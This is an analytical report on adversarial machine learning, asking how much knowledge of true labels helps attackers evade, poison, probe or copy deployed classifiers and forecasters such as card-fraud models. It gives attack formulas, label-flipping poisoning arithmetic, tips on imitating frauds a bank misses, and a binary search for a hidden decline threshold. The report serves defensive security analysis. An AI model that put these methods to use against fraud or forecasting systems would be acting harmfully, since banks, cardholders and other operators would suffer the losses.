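# Protecting ground-truth labels in deployed machine learning: what attackers gain from correct labels and how systems withhold them

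## What a true label is and who can learn it

A machine-learning classifier takes in a description of a case and outputs a category, such as fraudulent or genuine, or a score. Engineers train it on past cases whose correct answers they already have. Once deployed, it classifies new cases, and the correct answers to many of these become available later, when a cardholder disputes a charge, a biopsy result comes back or an auditor opens the file. The correct answer is called the true label, or ground truth. Operators need true labels to measure how often the model errs and to train a better one. True labels can also help an outsider fool the model, copy it or find out whose records it was trained on, so operators have some reason to control who else learns them. How strong that reason is depends on whether the outsider already knows the answer and whether a guess would work as well.

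### Input, prediction, decision and true label

For example, a bank might run a fraud model on card payments. The input is the payment record, which lists the amount, merchant, country, time of day and device. The prediction is the model's output for that record, such as a score of 0.91 or the class "fraud". The decision is what the bank then does, such as declining the payment, approving it or holding it for staff to review. The true label is whether the person paying had the right to use the card.

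A prediction is separate from the decision based on it. The bank chooses the score above which it refuses a payment, and it may add other rules, such as approving anything under five pounds or refusing anything from a blocked device. Two payments with the same score can therefore get different decisions. The customer at the till sees only the decision. Outcome feedback is any sign of what happened to a case, whether it reveals the decision or the true label.

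The true label of an input is independent of the model. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) write it as a function $gt$ that assigns to each input $x$ its correct label $gt(x)$. The model has its own function from inputs to classes, and an error is any $x$ on which the two functions differ.

Here are 10,000 payments, with invented figures. For simplicity the bank declines exactly those payments that its model classes as fraud.

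| | Declined | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Genuine | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly declines 1% of the genuine payments. Suppose an outsider sees all the decisions but no true labels. If he uses each decision as a guess at the truth (a substitute label), he will be right for 9,881 of 10,000 payments. This is slightly worse than calling every payment genuine, which would be right for 9,900. His guesses are much more reliable for approved payments, of which only about one in 490 is fraudulent, than for declined ones. Only 80 of the 179 declined payments are fraudulent, so reading "declined" as "fraud" is wrong more often than right. The true labels would show him which 119 of his guesses are wrong.

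### Where labels come from, and why many never arrive

The operator of a system learns a true label when somebody complains, somebody checks, or enough time passes. A tax authority audits a sample of returns. A lender waits to see whether the borrower repays. Bank staff investigate some payments, mostly ones the model has flagged, and don't have time to check the rest.

The bank that issued a payment card usually learns of fraud when the cardholder reports a charge she did not make. The bank may then file a chargeback, a formal demand for the money back. According to *Fraud Alerts and Chargeback Notifications*, documentation from the payment firm Coinflow, the chargeback sometimes follows the first fraud alert by days or weeks, and some alerts lead to no chargeback. A payment that nobody disputes counts as genuine once enough time has passed. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial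 Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (2025) reports that fraud labels commonly arrive one to six months after the prediction.

Label delay is the time between a prediction and the moment its true label becomes available to a given party, so it can differ from one party to another. In a card fraud case, the thief has no delay because he already knows the charge is fraudulent. The cardholder may find out on the day she reads her statement, the payment firm when the alert comes in, and the engineers who retrain the model some months later.

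A good many labels never reach the engineers. Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, a preprint from the card company Mastercard, describes three gates between a fraud and its label. The bank has to approve the payment ($A=1$), somebody has to report the fraud ($R=1$), and the report has to arrive before the training date ($M=1$). The operator holds a label only when

$$O = A \cdot R \cdot M = 1,$$

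so a single zero is enough to lose it. Dhama illustrates this with 10,000 frauds (again invented figures, not Mastercard's data). The bank declines 4,000. Of the 6,000 it approves, 2,000 go unreported, because the sums are small, the cardholder does not notice or the issuing bank absorbs the loss. Another 1,500 reports come too late for training. That leaves 2,500 labels, of which roughly 200 are wrong.

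The bank in the table above declines 80 of its 100 frauds. At the same reporting and timing rates, about 13 of the other 20 produce a report, and about 8 of those reports arrive in time. So the better a fraud model works, the fewer confirmed frauds its operator has to learn from. An attacker looking for the bank's labelled frauds would find a small, unrepresentative selection.

A declined payment can't lead to a chargeback, since no money moved and there is nothing to dispute. Dhama treats the label of such a payment as permanently lost, which is a little too strong as a general rule, because a bank can recover some of these labels by asking cardholders whether they attempted the payment, if they answer. The problem is harder in lending. Somebody knows whether a declined card was in a thief's hands, but a rejected applicant never received a loan, so there is no repayment or default to learn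 about.

Even the labels that do arrive are only records, which can differ from the truth. A customer may forget a purchase and dispute it, so that a genuine payment is recorded as fraud, or a clerk may file a real fraud under a generic chargeback code, so that it is left out of the fraud count. Dhama also excludes first-party fraud, in which the cardholder makes a purchase and then disputes it, because the fraudster's own complaint produces the label. An operator who wants to protect "the ground truth" can therefore restrict access only to the recorded labels.

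### Who sees them

Quite a few parties besides the operator come across true labels, or something close to them, in the ordinary course of business.

- The person judged sees the decision and often knows the true label better than the operator does. Each of the 99 genuine customers in the table knows that the bank got it wrong. A patient waiting for a diagnosis is in the opposite position and learns the label only when somebody tells her.
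- Merchants learn of fraud through chargebacks, on payments that went through. On a declined payment they usually know no more than the till shows.
- Business partners may receive labels in bulk. Coinflow gets fraud alerts directly from the card networks and attaches the type of fraud and the amount to the original payment record, which puts input and label side by side. It also blocks the customer's account at once, and a customer who finds the account blocked has received outcome feedback, though an alert is still only a cardholder's claim.
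- Labelling contractors see the inputs and write the labels themselves. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, suggests in NCSC's *Machine learning principles* that where an operator cannot vet its labellers it should split the dataset so that none of them has access to all of it. The worry there is deliberate mislabelling. The split would also limit what one contractor could carry off.
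- Entrants in a machine-learning competition get test inputs without the answers, plus scores that the organisers compute from the answers.
- The public sees some labels whatever the operator does. Court judgments and election results are examples, and a model that forecasts either has no ground truth to hide once the day has come.

### Attackers who know the answer and attackers who do not

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019), a survey of attacks and defences, describes two ways for a tampered digital input to reach a classifier. An adversarial source originates the input himself. He may have his own stock of labelled examples, from which he picks one, alters it and submits it. An intercepting attacker, for whom the survey uses the older term "man-in-the-middle", alters an honest party's input on its way to the model.

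In card payments, a thief who types in a stolen card number is an adversarial source. An intercepting attacker might be someone with malicious software on a shop's checkout server who can change fields in other people's payment records before they reach the bank. The thief knows that his payment is fraudulent, but the intruder does not know which hundred of the ten thousand records passing through the server are frauds. The difference matters because, as Miller and colleagues point out, research on fooling classifiers had generally assumed that the attacker knows the true label.

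Miller and colleagues go too far in assuming that an attacker who intercepts a sample does not know its true label. An attacker who intercepts a photograph of a stop sign can label it by looking at it. Ignorance is a fair assumption for payment records, and for tissue slides unless the attacker is a pathologist. Physical tampering, which Miller and colleagues set aside in this analysis, is another exception, since a vandal who defaces a road sign did not make it but can read it. For label secrecy, the division that matters is between attackers who can work out the label themselves and those who cannot. The distinction between making a sample and intercepting one is a good first approximation to it. Miller and colleagues also note that standard encryption of the link defeats interception, which removes part of the threat without any need to protect labels.

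Withholding the true label from the thief achieves nothing, because he already knows the payment is fraudulent. When the terminal shows "declined", he also learns the decision and knows that the model was right. The bank may never learn this, because a declined payment produces no chargeback. The bank could only withhold the decision or the reason for it, and the decision is hard to hide because the thief sees whether he gets the goods.

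Label secrecy protects against people who don't already know the labels. They include an intruder on the server, a competitor who has real payment records but doesn't know which were fraudulent, a partner firm that holds half the data, and a contestant who wants to see the answers. The thief is also one of them, because he knows only about his own payments and would learn about other people's from a list of last month's labels. Several of these parties never tamper with anything. CyBOK's *Security and Privacy of AI* (2023) separates passive attackers, who observe and draw inferences, from active ones, who change how they operate. This roughly matches the older distinction between honest-but-curious and fully malicious parties.

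### What the attacks are called

An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time so that the model gets it wrong, as when the thief splits one large purchase into several small ones. A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the resulting model makes errors. Miller and colleagues recount an early example in which attackers sent innocent-looking emails from a blacklisted address. The spam filter added them to its training data labelled as spam and became worse at recognizing spam.

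A surrogate model is a model the attacker trains to stand in for the target, often by sending the target many inputs and using its answers as training labels. The attacker can then practice evasion attacks on the surrogate in private. Membership inference means working out whether a record was in a model's training data, for instance whether the data included a particular person's payments. Attribute inference means working out a hidden field of a record, such as the cardholder's income, from the model and the record's other fields.

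Two established terms invite misreading. A "label-only attack" has nothing to do with true labels. The label in question is the model's predicted class, and "only" means that the attacker gets no confidence scores with it; Fenaux and Kerschbaum likewise use "model labels" for predicted classes and "model scores" for the numbers behind them. "Label leaking" belongs to research on adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on deliberately altered inputs. If they compute the alteration with the help of the true label, the alteration can carry traces of that label, and the model may learn to pick up the traces instead of becoming harder to fool. No outsider has learned anything. (The near-identical "label leakage" is worse behaved. Data scientists use it for a training field that gives away the answer by mistake, and some authors also use it for real disclosure of labels to a partner.)

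### What security guidance has to say

The NCSC's principles come closest to a general rule. DataGuidance's *UK* (2024), a notice from a regulatory news service, dates the first edition to August 2022 and the current one to 22 May 2024. Principle 1.3 is to minimise an adversary's knowledge. Because attackers usually begin with reconnaissance, the NCSC advises organisations to weigh the benefit of publishing details of a model's performance, architecture or training data against the help this gives attackers. Under Principle 3.1, a running system should give users the answer they need without unnecessary detail, reserving finer output for trusted roles and giving everyone else coarser or slower output. The NCSC concedes that some attacks still work from the bare output, although they are harder, and that visible outputs help honest users notice when a system is working incorrectly.

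The NCSC's principles do not list the true labels of live cases among the things to withhold. They discuss labels as part of the training data, where the concern is that someone will corrupt them, and they advise buying labels from trusted suppliers, vetting the people who write them, and being able to roll back if bad ones get in. Principle 3.1 could be extended to true labels without much difficulty. If a model's output for a given input helps an attacker, the correct answer for the same input might well help him further, because it reveals whether the output was an error. The NCSC does not make this extension, and whether the extra help is significant depends on the attack.

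## How true labels help an attacker alter inputs or training data

### Where the label enters an evasion attack

The standard recipe for fooling a classifier has the true label written into it. The attacker takes an input $x$ whose true label is $y$ and searches for an altered version $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; L(x', y; \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

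Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which the attacker knows or approximates. $L$ is the loss, which training minimises, and it rises as the probability the model gives class $y$ falls. The condition on the right, the perturbation limit, keeps $x'$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so that neither a person nor an automatic check is likely to notice the change. The attack is untargeted, meaning it succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class.

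The simplest method of this kind is the fast gradient sign method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, write as

$$X^{adv} = X + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big),$$

where $J$ is their name for the loss. For an image, the gradient $\nabla_X J$ lists, pixel by pixel, whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises it. Iterative attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

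A two-class fraud model might multiply each feature of a payment by a weight, add up the results and output "fraud" when the total is above zero. An attacker who wants it to misclassify a fraudulent payment shifts the features to lower the total, and he makes exactly the opposite shift for a genuine payment. The true label $y$ therefore tells him only which way to shift the features. Shifting them the wrong way makes a correct decision harder to overturn or corrects a wrong one.

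An attacker doesn't need the true label for a targeted attack. He replaces $y$ with the class he wants the model to predict and lowers the loss instead of raising it. For example, an attacker who wants every payment approved can push each one toward "genuine" without knowing which are fraudulent. Whether he has caused an error in each case still depends on the true label.

### Attacks that put the model right

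An attacker who knows the model can change its decision without knowing the true label. Miller and colleagues point out that if the original decision was wrong, the change may correct it. They expect such failed attacks to be relatively common when the classifier often errs, but they give no figures.

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on the inputs the attacker alters, and let $r$ be the chance that changing a wrong decision makes it right. Suppose he can change any decision he likes. Without labels, he changes them all. The share $a$ that was right becomes wrong. Of the share $1-a$ that was wrong, a fraction $r$ becomes right and the rest stays wrong. The error rate afterwards is

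$$a + (1-r)(1-a) = 1 - r(1-a).$$

With labels, the attacker can alter only the inputs that the model gets right, so each alteration adds an error and the error rate reaches 1. Without labels, he also alters inputs that the model already gets wrong and corrects some of them, so each alteration adds a net average of only $a - r(1-a)$ errors.

With two classes, changing a wrong decision always makes it right, so $r = 1$. The last column of the table uses the invented example from the previous section, in which 80 of the 179 declined payments were fraudulent.

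| | $a = 0.98$ | $a = 0.70$ | Declined payments, $a = 0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate before the attack | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Error rate after, without labels | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Error rate after, with labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Net errors per altered input, without labels | 0.96 | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Net errors per altered input, with labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against a model that is right 98% of the time, labels are worth almost nothing to this attacker. At 70% they make each alteration two and a half times as productive. On the declined payments, a blind attacker would do the bank a favour: by turning all 179 refusals into approvals, he lets through 80 frauds and rescues 99 genuine customers. That bank's model is 98.8% accurate overall, so the headline accuracy is the wrong number to look at. What counts is the accuracy on the inputs the attacker touches, and for a rare class like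 fraud it can be below one half. (The count treats a missed fraud and a refused customer as equally bad. An intruder who is paid by the fraud would be quite happy with his 80.)

With more than two classes, $r$ is smaller. Kurakin and colleagues tested a network trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The network ranked the true class first for 78.4% of unaltered photographs and among the first five for 94.0%. The true class therefore ranked second to fifth in about 72% of the errors. If an attack always moves a photograph into the second-ranked class, $r$ is at most 0.72, and the error rate afterwards is at least 84%.

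An attacker facing many classes can lower $r$ further by choosing a target class. Kurakin and colleagues describe an attack that aims at the class the model considers least likely. That class is almost never the true one, and the attacker can identify it from the model's output alone. When they repeated the step many times, this label-free attack cut the ordinary network's accuracy on photographs to 0.7% at the largest perturbation limit in their comparison, while the iterative attack that used the true label cut it to 25.9%. The label-free attack also reduced accuracy more at every smaller limit. The attacker lacks this option with two classes, because the least likely class is simply the other one. Miller and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for yes-or-no problems such as fraud, default and the presence of a disease.

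A blind attacker who sees confidence scores can do better than the table suggests. For example, the 70% model might be right on 90% of the inputs where its score is high and on 50% of the rest, with the two groups equally large. Changing decisions in the second group gains him nothing on balance. If he alters only inputs in the first group, his yield rises from 0.40 to 0.80 net errors per altered input. Scores can partly substitute for labels, so an operator who hides outcomes but publishes scores loses some of the protection that hiding outcomes provides.

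A tight perturbation limit puts the blind attacker at a disadvantage, because inputs that the model gets wrong tend to lie near the boundary between classes, where a small change is enough to flip the decision. Suppose again that the model is 70% accurate and there are two classes, and that the limit lets him flip every wrong decision but only half of the right ones. For every 100 inputs, he then causes 35 new errors but corrects 30 existing ones. An attacker with labels could cause the same 35 errors without correcting any.

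### The model's own prediction as a substitute

An attacker without the true label already has a good guess at it, which is the model's prediction. When the model is right, the two labels match, so an attack using either one is the same calculation. The attacks differ only on the share $1-a$ of inputs that the model gets wrong. An attacker who has a better model, or who can judge the case by looking at it, can use that instead to decide which of the target's decisions to leave alone.

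Kurakin and colleagues explicitly recommend using the predicted label instead of the true one, but for a different reason. While studying adversarial training, they found that a network trained on images altered by the fast gradient sign method was much more accurate on test images altered the same way than on the originals. Its accuracy on the altered images was therefore not a valid measure of robustness.

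Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to label leaking. In the two-class fraud model above, a downward shift means "fraud" and an upward shift means "genuine", so a model that learns to recognise the shift can infer the label from it. They count a label as leaked when the model correctly classifies an altered example made using the true label but misclassifies the version made without it. The effect disappeared with attacks that don't use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because many small steps change the input in a less regular way.

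They then re-examined an older adversarially trained model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that it had leaked at most 79 labels on the 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed the leak because the altered digits still produced more errors than the originals at every perturbation size they list. They advise replacing the true label with the model's most likely class when testing robustness, so that the perturbation reveals only what the model would have predicted anyway.

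Knowing the true label hurts the attacker in a narrow case, a one-step attack on a model that engineers have trained against that same attack. A determined attacker would use an iterative method instead. The advice also does not refute Miller and colleagues' argument. Kurakin and colleagues note that researchers are typically interested only in altered images whose originals the model classified correctly. Researchers need the true labels to discard the images that the model got wrong at the start, and discarding them removes every case in which an attack made without true labels could backfire.

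In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) compared the fast gradient sign method, using the true label, with two one-step variants that don't need it, one aimed at the least likely class and the other at a random class. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the true-label version reduced accuracy more, both for a normally trained network and for networks trained against each of the three attacks. They saw similar trends on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and used the true-label version for the rest of their work.

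Vivek and colleagues used a harsher test than usual. They saved the network after every pass through the training data and tested the finished network on altered images generated from each saved version. Adversarially trained networks that resisted images generated from their own final version did badly against images from earlier ones. They conclude that such training causes a network to generate weak attacks but does not make it robust.

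Vivek and colleagues did not test the predicted label, so their results conflict less with those of Kurakin and colleagues than they appear to. Pushing an image away from one class also differs from pushing it towards a particular distant class, so their comparison does not separate the value of the label from the difficulty of the goal. The ranking may even be reversed on ImageNet, where Kurakin and colleagues report error rates of roughly 63% to 69% with the true label and 69% to 73% when aiming at the least likely class in one step, over similar though not identical perturbation limits. A clean experiment would run the same attack with the true label and then with the predicted label, on a model that is often wrong.

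An attacker can sometimes fool a classifier without knowing what its classes are. Many developers take a public, pretrained image network and retrain only its last layer for their own task. *Headless Horseman* (Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on such a model that uses no true labels and requires knowing only the public part. The attack runs each image through a public ImageNet classifier, picks one of the classes ranked highly, and alters the image to look more like that class. The ImageNet classes need not include the right answer. The attack raised the victim's error on CIFAR-10 from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, about half of that increase.

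### Poisoning with estimated labels

A poisoning attack takes effect only later, on inputs the attacker does not control, so to plan it he needs some idea of the correct labels for those inputs. Liu, Si and colleagues (2019) tested how much it helps to know those labels exactly in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*.

Semi-supervised learning is for operators who have labels for a few examples and none for the rest. In label propagation, the main version that Liu and colleagues attacked, the algorithm links every pair of examples with a weight that grows with their similarity, then spreads the known labels along the links. The predictions for the unlabelled examples are

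$$\hat{y}_u = K y_l ,$$

where $y_l$ holds the known labels and $K$ is a matrix computed from the similarities. The attacker may change the known labels by a small amount $\delta$. If he also knows the true labels $y_u$ of the unlabelled examples, he chooses $\delta$ to maximise $\|K(y_l + \delta) - y_u\|^2$. If he doesn't, he puts the model's own estimates $\hat{y}_u$ in place of $y_u$. Since $\hat{y}_u = K y_l$, the known labels cancel and he maximises $\|K\delta\|^2$.

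Liu and colleagues ran the attack with true labels and with estimated labels on four datasets. In cadata and E2006, the model predicts a number. In mnist17, which contains handwritten 1s and 7s, and in rcv1, it chooses between two classes. On the numerical tasks, the attack was only slightly weaker with estimated labels. On the two-class tasks, both versions chose the same labels to flip, except on rcv1 when the attacker could flip just one. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the estimates to weaken the attack. They conclude that hiding the ground truth cannot protect these models, because an attacker can use estimates instead.

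For the models they tested, this looks right. As a general rule it goes too far, and the algebra for the numerical tasks shows why. Write $e = \hat{y}_u - y_u$ for the errors the model makes before anyone attacks it. The quantity that the fully informed attacker maximises is then

$$\|K\delta + e\|^2 = \|K\delta\|^2 + 2\,(K\delta)\cdot e + \|e\|^2 .$$

The blind attacker already maximises the first term, and the last term does not depend on $\delta$. The true labels can therefore help only through the middle term, which is zero if the model makes no errors.

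On mnist17, the model was 98.46% accurate before the attack, so the estimated labels differed from the true ones for about one digit in 65. Using estimated labels instead of true ones could hardly have changed the result.

Hiding the labels also made little difference on cadata, even though the model there was inaccurate, with a typical error of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle term may explain why. $K$ has no negative entries, so the blind attacker's best plan is to raise all the known labels together or lower them all together, with more weight on the influential ones. The middle term then depends on whether the model's errors lean one way overall, and a model can be far off on individual cases without such a lean. If the model does put most values too high, for example, an attacker who has the true labels knows to push further up, while the blind attacker has to guess the direction.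 If he guesses wrong and has a small budget, he can reduce the model's error.

In two-class tasks, the model's accuracy matters more directly. The blind attacker flips whichever known labels change the most predictions, whether or not those predictions were right. Suppose that flipping label A changes 100 predictions, of which 60 were right, and that flipping label B changes 50, all of them right. He picks A, which creates 60 errors but corrects 40, for a net gain of 20. An attacker who knew the true labels would pick B and gain 50. Flips like A, which correct many errors, are very rare when the model is 98% accurate but could be common at 70%.

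The experiment hid only the true labels of the unlabelled examples from the attacker. He could see and edit every label the operator held, and he had the data needed to compute the similarities. Flipping three labels was enough to reduce the mnist17 model's accuracy to 50%. Protecting the stored labels against reading and tampering would have stopped this attack.

### Forecasting, where nobody has the label yet

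A forecasting model predicts future values, such as the traffic on a road over the next hour. The true labels don't exist yet when an attacker tampers with live data, so the attacker has to use a substitute, even if the operator doesn't keep labels secret. Forecasting is therefore a good test of how well substitutes work.

Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, attacked a model that predicts traffic from 325 road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their attacker alters the readings of 10% of the sensors. In place of the future traffic he uses the model's own forecast plus a little random noise. They add the noise to vary the direction of the attack, but it has another use. If the attacker takes the unaltered forecast as the "truth", the measured error at the start is exactly zero and so is its gradient, which leaves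 the method with no direction to move in. (A predicted class does not cause this trouble, because the model almost never gives a class a probability of exactly 1.)

Without true labels, the attack raised the average error from 1.975 to 6.13, or 3.1 times the original. With them, it raised the average error from 2.03 to 6.47, or 3.2 times the original. This difference would hardly justify an effort to keep the labels secret, and the labels don't account for all of it. The attacker with true labels could also see the latest traffic readings, which the other attacker had to estimate, and the researchers retrained the forecasting model between the two runs.

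On a second dataset, from Los Angeles, the model was much less accurate before the attack, with an average error of 6.35. At its strongest, the label-free attack raised the error only to 7.94. Poor substitute labels might be part of the reason, but Liu, Liu and Jiang report no run with true labels on that dataset, so their results don't show whether this is the case.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the substitution on larger models in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* They tested six general-purpose forecasting models on eight datasets, including electricity, weather and sales, and treated each model's original forecast as the label because the future values are unavailable. An attacker with full knowledge of TimesFM raised its error by up to about 50 times. For the three other models attacked this way, the average rise on any dataset was at most 1.63 times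 the original error. Zhang and colleagues warn that their measure can exaggerate the damage where the original error was very small.

In one result, an attacker who could only query the forecasting model UniTS reduced its error on a dataset of US births by about 1%, so the attack slightly improved the forecasts. This is like an attack on a classifier changing a wrong decision into a right one. The effect is tiny and could be noise, and UniTS resisted this type of attack on every dataset, but the result confirms that an attack using a substitute label is not guaranteed to increase the model's error.

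They also ran targeted attacks, in which the attacker stretches, flips or tilts the original forecast and steers the model towards the altered version. The attacker needs no label for this, even in principle. Someone who would profit from a demand forecast that drifts upwards only has to know the original forecast.

Some research on forecasting attacks still uses true labels. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes earlier attacks that measure the loss against the real future values, a practice carried over from image research. The paper also points out that forecasting models read overlapping windows of data, and that existing attacks may alter the same moment differently in each window it appears in. Nobody could feed such contradictory data to a real system. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) still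 defines the attacker's goal by the true future values and assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the forecaster, on the ground that a defence should withstand the worst case. That assumption is sensible for designing a defence but poor for estimating what a real attacker would do, since no real attacker has the next hour's readings.

An attacker working on live data also has to choose when to attack. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who intercepts household electricity readings as they arrive and sees only a recent stretch of them. It proposes attacking only when the model is confident, and reports errors up to 2.42 times as large with fewer than 10% of the time steps altered. This is a good approach for an attacker without labels because, as in the 70% example above, a confident forecast is more likely to be a good substitute for the truth.

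However, the rule they specify seems to trigger attacks when the model is unsure. It selects moments when the model's prediction interval, the range predicted to contain the next value, is unusually wide. They treat a wide interval as a sign of confidence, although they explain earlier in the paper that intervals widen when the data are noisy or volatile. They also measure the error only at the steps they altered, so part of the increase may come from picking moments that were hard to forecast anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence for attacking when the model is confident.

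The older results have held up fairly well under the conditions researchers originally tested. Kurakin and colleagues recommended substituting the model's own output for true labels as a fix for laboratory tests. That substitution is now a working method for attacking live forecasts, and it does serious damage. None of these experiments compares true and substitute labels on a two-class model that is often wrong, the case where true labels are most valuable according to the arithmetic.

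### Models that keep learning after deployment

Some models keep updating on the inputs they receive after deployment, a technique called test-time adaptation. They do this without true labels, for instance by changing their parameters to make their predictions more confident. An attacker can therefore poison such a model just by submitting inputs, and the operator can't prevent this by withholding true labels.

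*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier studies exaggerated this danger by assuming too powerful an attacker. One earlier attack used the model's current parameters, which change constantly on the operator's servers, and other users' inputs from the same batch. Another injected all its poisoned data before adaptation began. The paper's attacker has only the model's original parameters and the answers to their own queries, uses these to train a surrogate model, and must share the input stream with honest users. Under these conditions, the adaptation methods were more robust than researchers had believed, although the new attack did more harm than the older ones.

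In this setting, lacking other users' inputs hinders the attacker more than lacking labels. He makes his poisoned inputs from images he chooses, which can be public, and he can usually see what they show. Su and colleagues give him two possible goals. The first requires no labels. He alters images to make the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, which disrupts methods that learn by increasing the model's confidence. An operator can weaken this attack with a simple rule that excludes inputs with uncertain predictions. Under the second goal, the attacker gets past this rule by making the model confident in a wrong class. He then needs to know the true class or guess it well, but only for the images hechose.

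## How true labels help an attacker find errors and copy a model

Evasion and poisoning attacks create errors, but every deployed model also makes errors of its own, and an outsider who can find those may not need to create any. To know that the model got a case wrong, he needs both its prediction and the true label. To copy the model, he can train on either predictions or true labels, though the resulting copies will differ somewhat.

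### Finding errors the model already makes

In the payment example, the bank missed 20 frauds and declined 99 genuine payments. The table shows how much each kind of information narrows the search for these errors.

| What the outsider knows | Missed frauds | Genuine payments declined |
|---|---|---|
| Neither decisions nor true labels | 20 among 10,000 | 99 among 10,000 |
| Decisions only | 20 among 9,821 | 99 among 179 |
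| True labels only | 20 among 100 | 99 among 9,900 |
| Both | all 20 | all 99 |

Decisions alone hardly help an attacker find the missed frauds, because only about one approved payment in 491 is fraudulent. An outsider without true labels would have to check payments one by one, perhaps by ringing cardholders, and would make about 470 calls on average before reaching the first fraud. True labels narrow the list to 100 frauds, and adding the decisions leaves exactly the 20 that were missed. Decisions alone are more useful for finding wrongly declined customers. A rival bank looking for people with a grievance could start from the 179 refusals, more than half of which were mistaken.

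Every payment in a chargeback file went through, so someone with the file can identify frauds the bank missed without ever seeing the bank's decisions. At the reporting rates used earlier, the file would contain about 13 of the 20 missed frauds.

A thief can reuse these errors without solving the optimisation problem behind an evasion attack. A fixed model always gives the same output for the same input, so he can imitate a fraud that got through by choosing the same kind of merchant, a similar amount and the same time of day. He hasn't altered any data, so a detector that looks for traces of alteration won't catch him. But he can't copy some fields (such as the card's spending history), the bank may retrain on the chargebacks, and a run of near-identical payments may trip another rule.

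The attacker learns more if he can also see the frauds that the bank caught. Suppose that 12 of the 20 missed frauds were small purchases at petrol stations, but only 3 of the 80 caught frauds were. The model then misses 80% of these petrol frauds (12 of 15) and 9% of the rest (8 of 85). With the chargeback file alone, he would see that many of the missed frauds were at petrol stations, but he could not tell whether the model is weak there or such fraud is just common.

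A thief who is already committing fraud can learn which frauds the bank misses from his own payments, without other people's labels. If the bank misses one fraud in five, he needs five attempts on average to find a payment that works, which he can then repeat. Having the labels would save him about four declined cards, so keeping them secret raises his costs but doesn't stop him.

Existing errors are much more common in image recognition, where anyone can tell the true label by looking at the picture. In the tests that Fenaux and Kerschbaum compiled, five well-known ImageNet networks misclassified between 22.66% and 29.05% of unaltered photographs. They object that the usual measure of an attack's success counts these errors as successes. One attack on the Inception-v3 network had a success rate of 45.4%, but the network's baseline error was 23.81%, more than half that figure. They therefore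 propose a score that subtracts the square of the baseline error from the square of the success rate, which gives this attack 0.149 out of a maximum of 1. An attacker who knows what the photographs show and can choose which one to submit can pick one that the network misclassifies without any alteration.

### Copying the errors or copying the skill

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate two goals that a copyist might have. Let $f$ be the target, $g$ the surrogate and $y$ the true label of an input $x$. Then

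$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr[g(x) = f(x)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Pr[g(x) = y].$$

Accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the target makes errors, because a surrogate with perfect fidelity repeats those errors and one with perfect accuracy does not. Jagielski and colleagues connect each goal to a motive. Someone stealing intellectual property wants a model that performs the task well, so he seeks accuracy, while someone preparing a later attack wants to know how the target behaves, so he seeks fidelity. They also define a stricter goal, functional equivalence, in which the surrogate agrees with the target on every possible input.

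A perfect copy of the bank's model has 100% fidelity and 98.81% accuracy. A flawless fraud detector has 98.81% fidelity and 100% accuracy, because it differs from the bank's model only on the 119 payments that the bank got wrong. A worthless surrogate that labels every payment genuine has 98.21% fidelity and 99% accuracy. For a rare class, then, both measures are hard to interpret unless the reader knows which inputs they cover. On the 100 frauds alone, the worthless surrogate matches the bank's model 20 times and the flawless detector matches it 80 times. Jagielski and colleagues leave the choice of inputs open in their definition of fidelity, and they note that an attacker planning evasion would care about altered inputs instead of ordinary ones.

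A flawless detector would be useless to a thief as a copy of the bank's, because it would have none of the bank's blind spots. If he also had the bank's decisions, he could use the detector to find those blind spots, since each disagreement between the two would be an error by the bank. A surrogate trained on true labels can be used the same way, but less reliably.

Recent experiments confirm that the two goals can favour different surrogates. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) copied a large model that classifies items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. A surrogate with a design called GPS reproduced the target's decisions best, but smaller surrogates with other designs often matched its accuracy. On one dataset the GPS surrogate was more accurate than the target, so it must have failed to copy some of the target's errors. Papers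 use these terms differently. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) uses "extraction accuracy" for how well a surrogate mimics the target's predictions, which this report calls fidelity.

### What queries find without any labels

Some attackers need no true labels at all to copy a model. Imagine a bank that declines every payment above a secret amount somewhere between £0 and £1,000. An outsider tries a payment of £500. If the bank approves it, he tries £750, and if the bank declines it, he tries £250. Each answer halves the range that could contain the cut-off, and after ten queries the range is

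$$\frac{£1{,}000}{2^{10}} \approx £0.98,$$

or about one part in a thousand. True labels add nothing to this search, since whether a £500 payment is fraudulent has no bearing on whether the bank declines it.

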